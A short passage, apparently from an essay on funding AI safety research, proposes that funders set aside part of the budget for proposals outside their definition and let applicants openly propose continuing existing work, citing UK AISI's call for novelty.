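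A funder could limit these costs by setting aside part of its budget, say 15%, for proposals that don't fit the definition, and assigning them to different reviewers. It could also invite applicants to say openly that they want to continue existing work and explain how it serves the goal. Some would be right that it does, and applicants would have less reason to disguise existing work as new. Both ideas are untested in AI safety, and the second depends on reviewers not marking down a proposal for admitting that it isn't new, even though funders may ask for novelty. UK AISI, for example, asked for research that would "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work".
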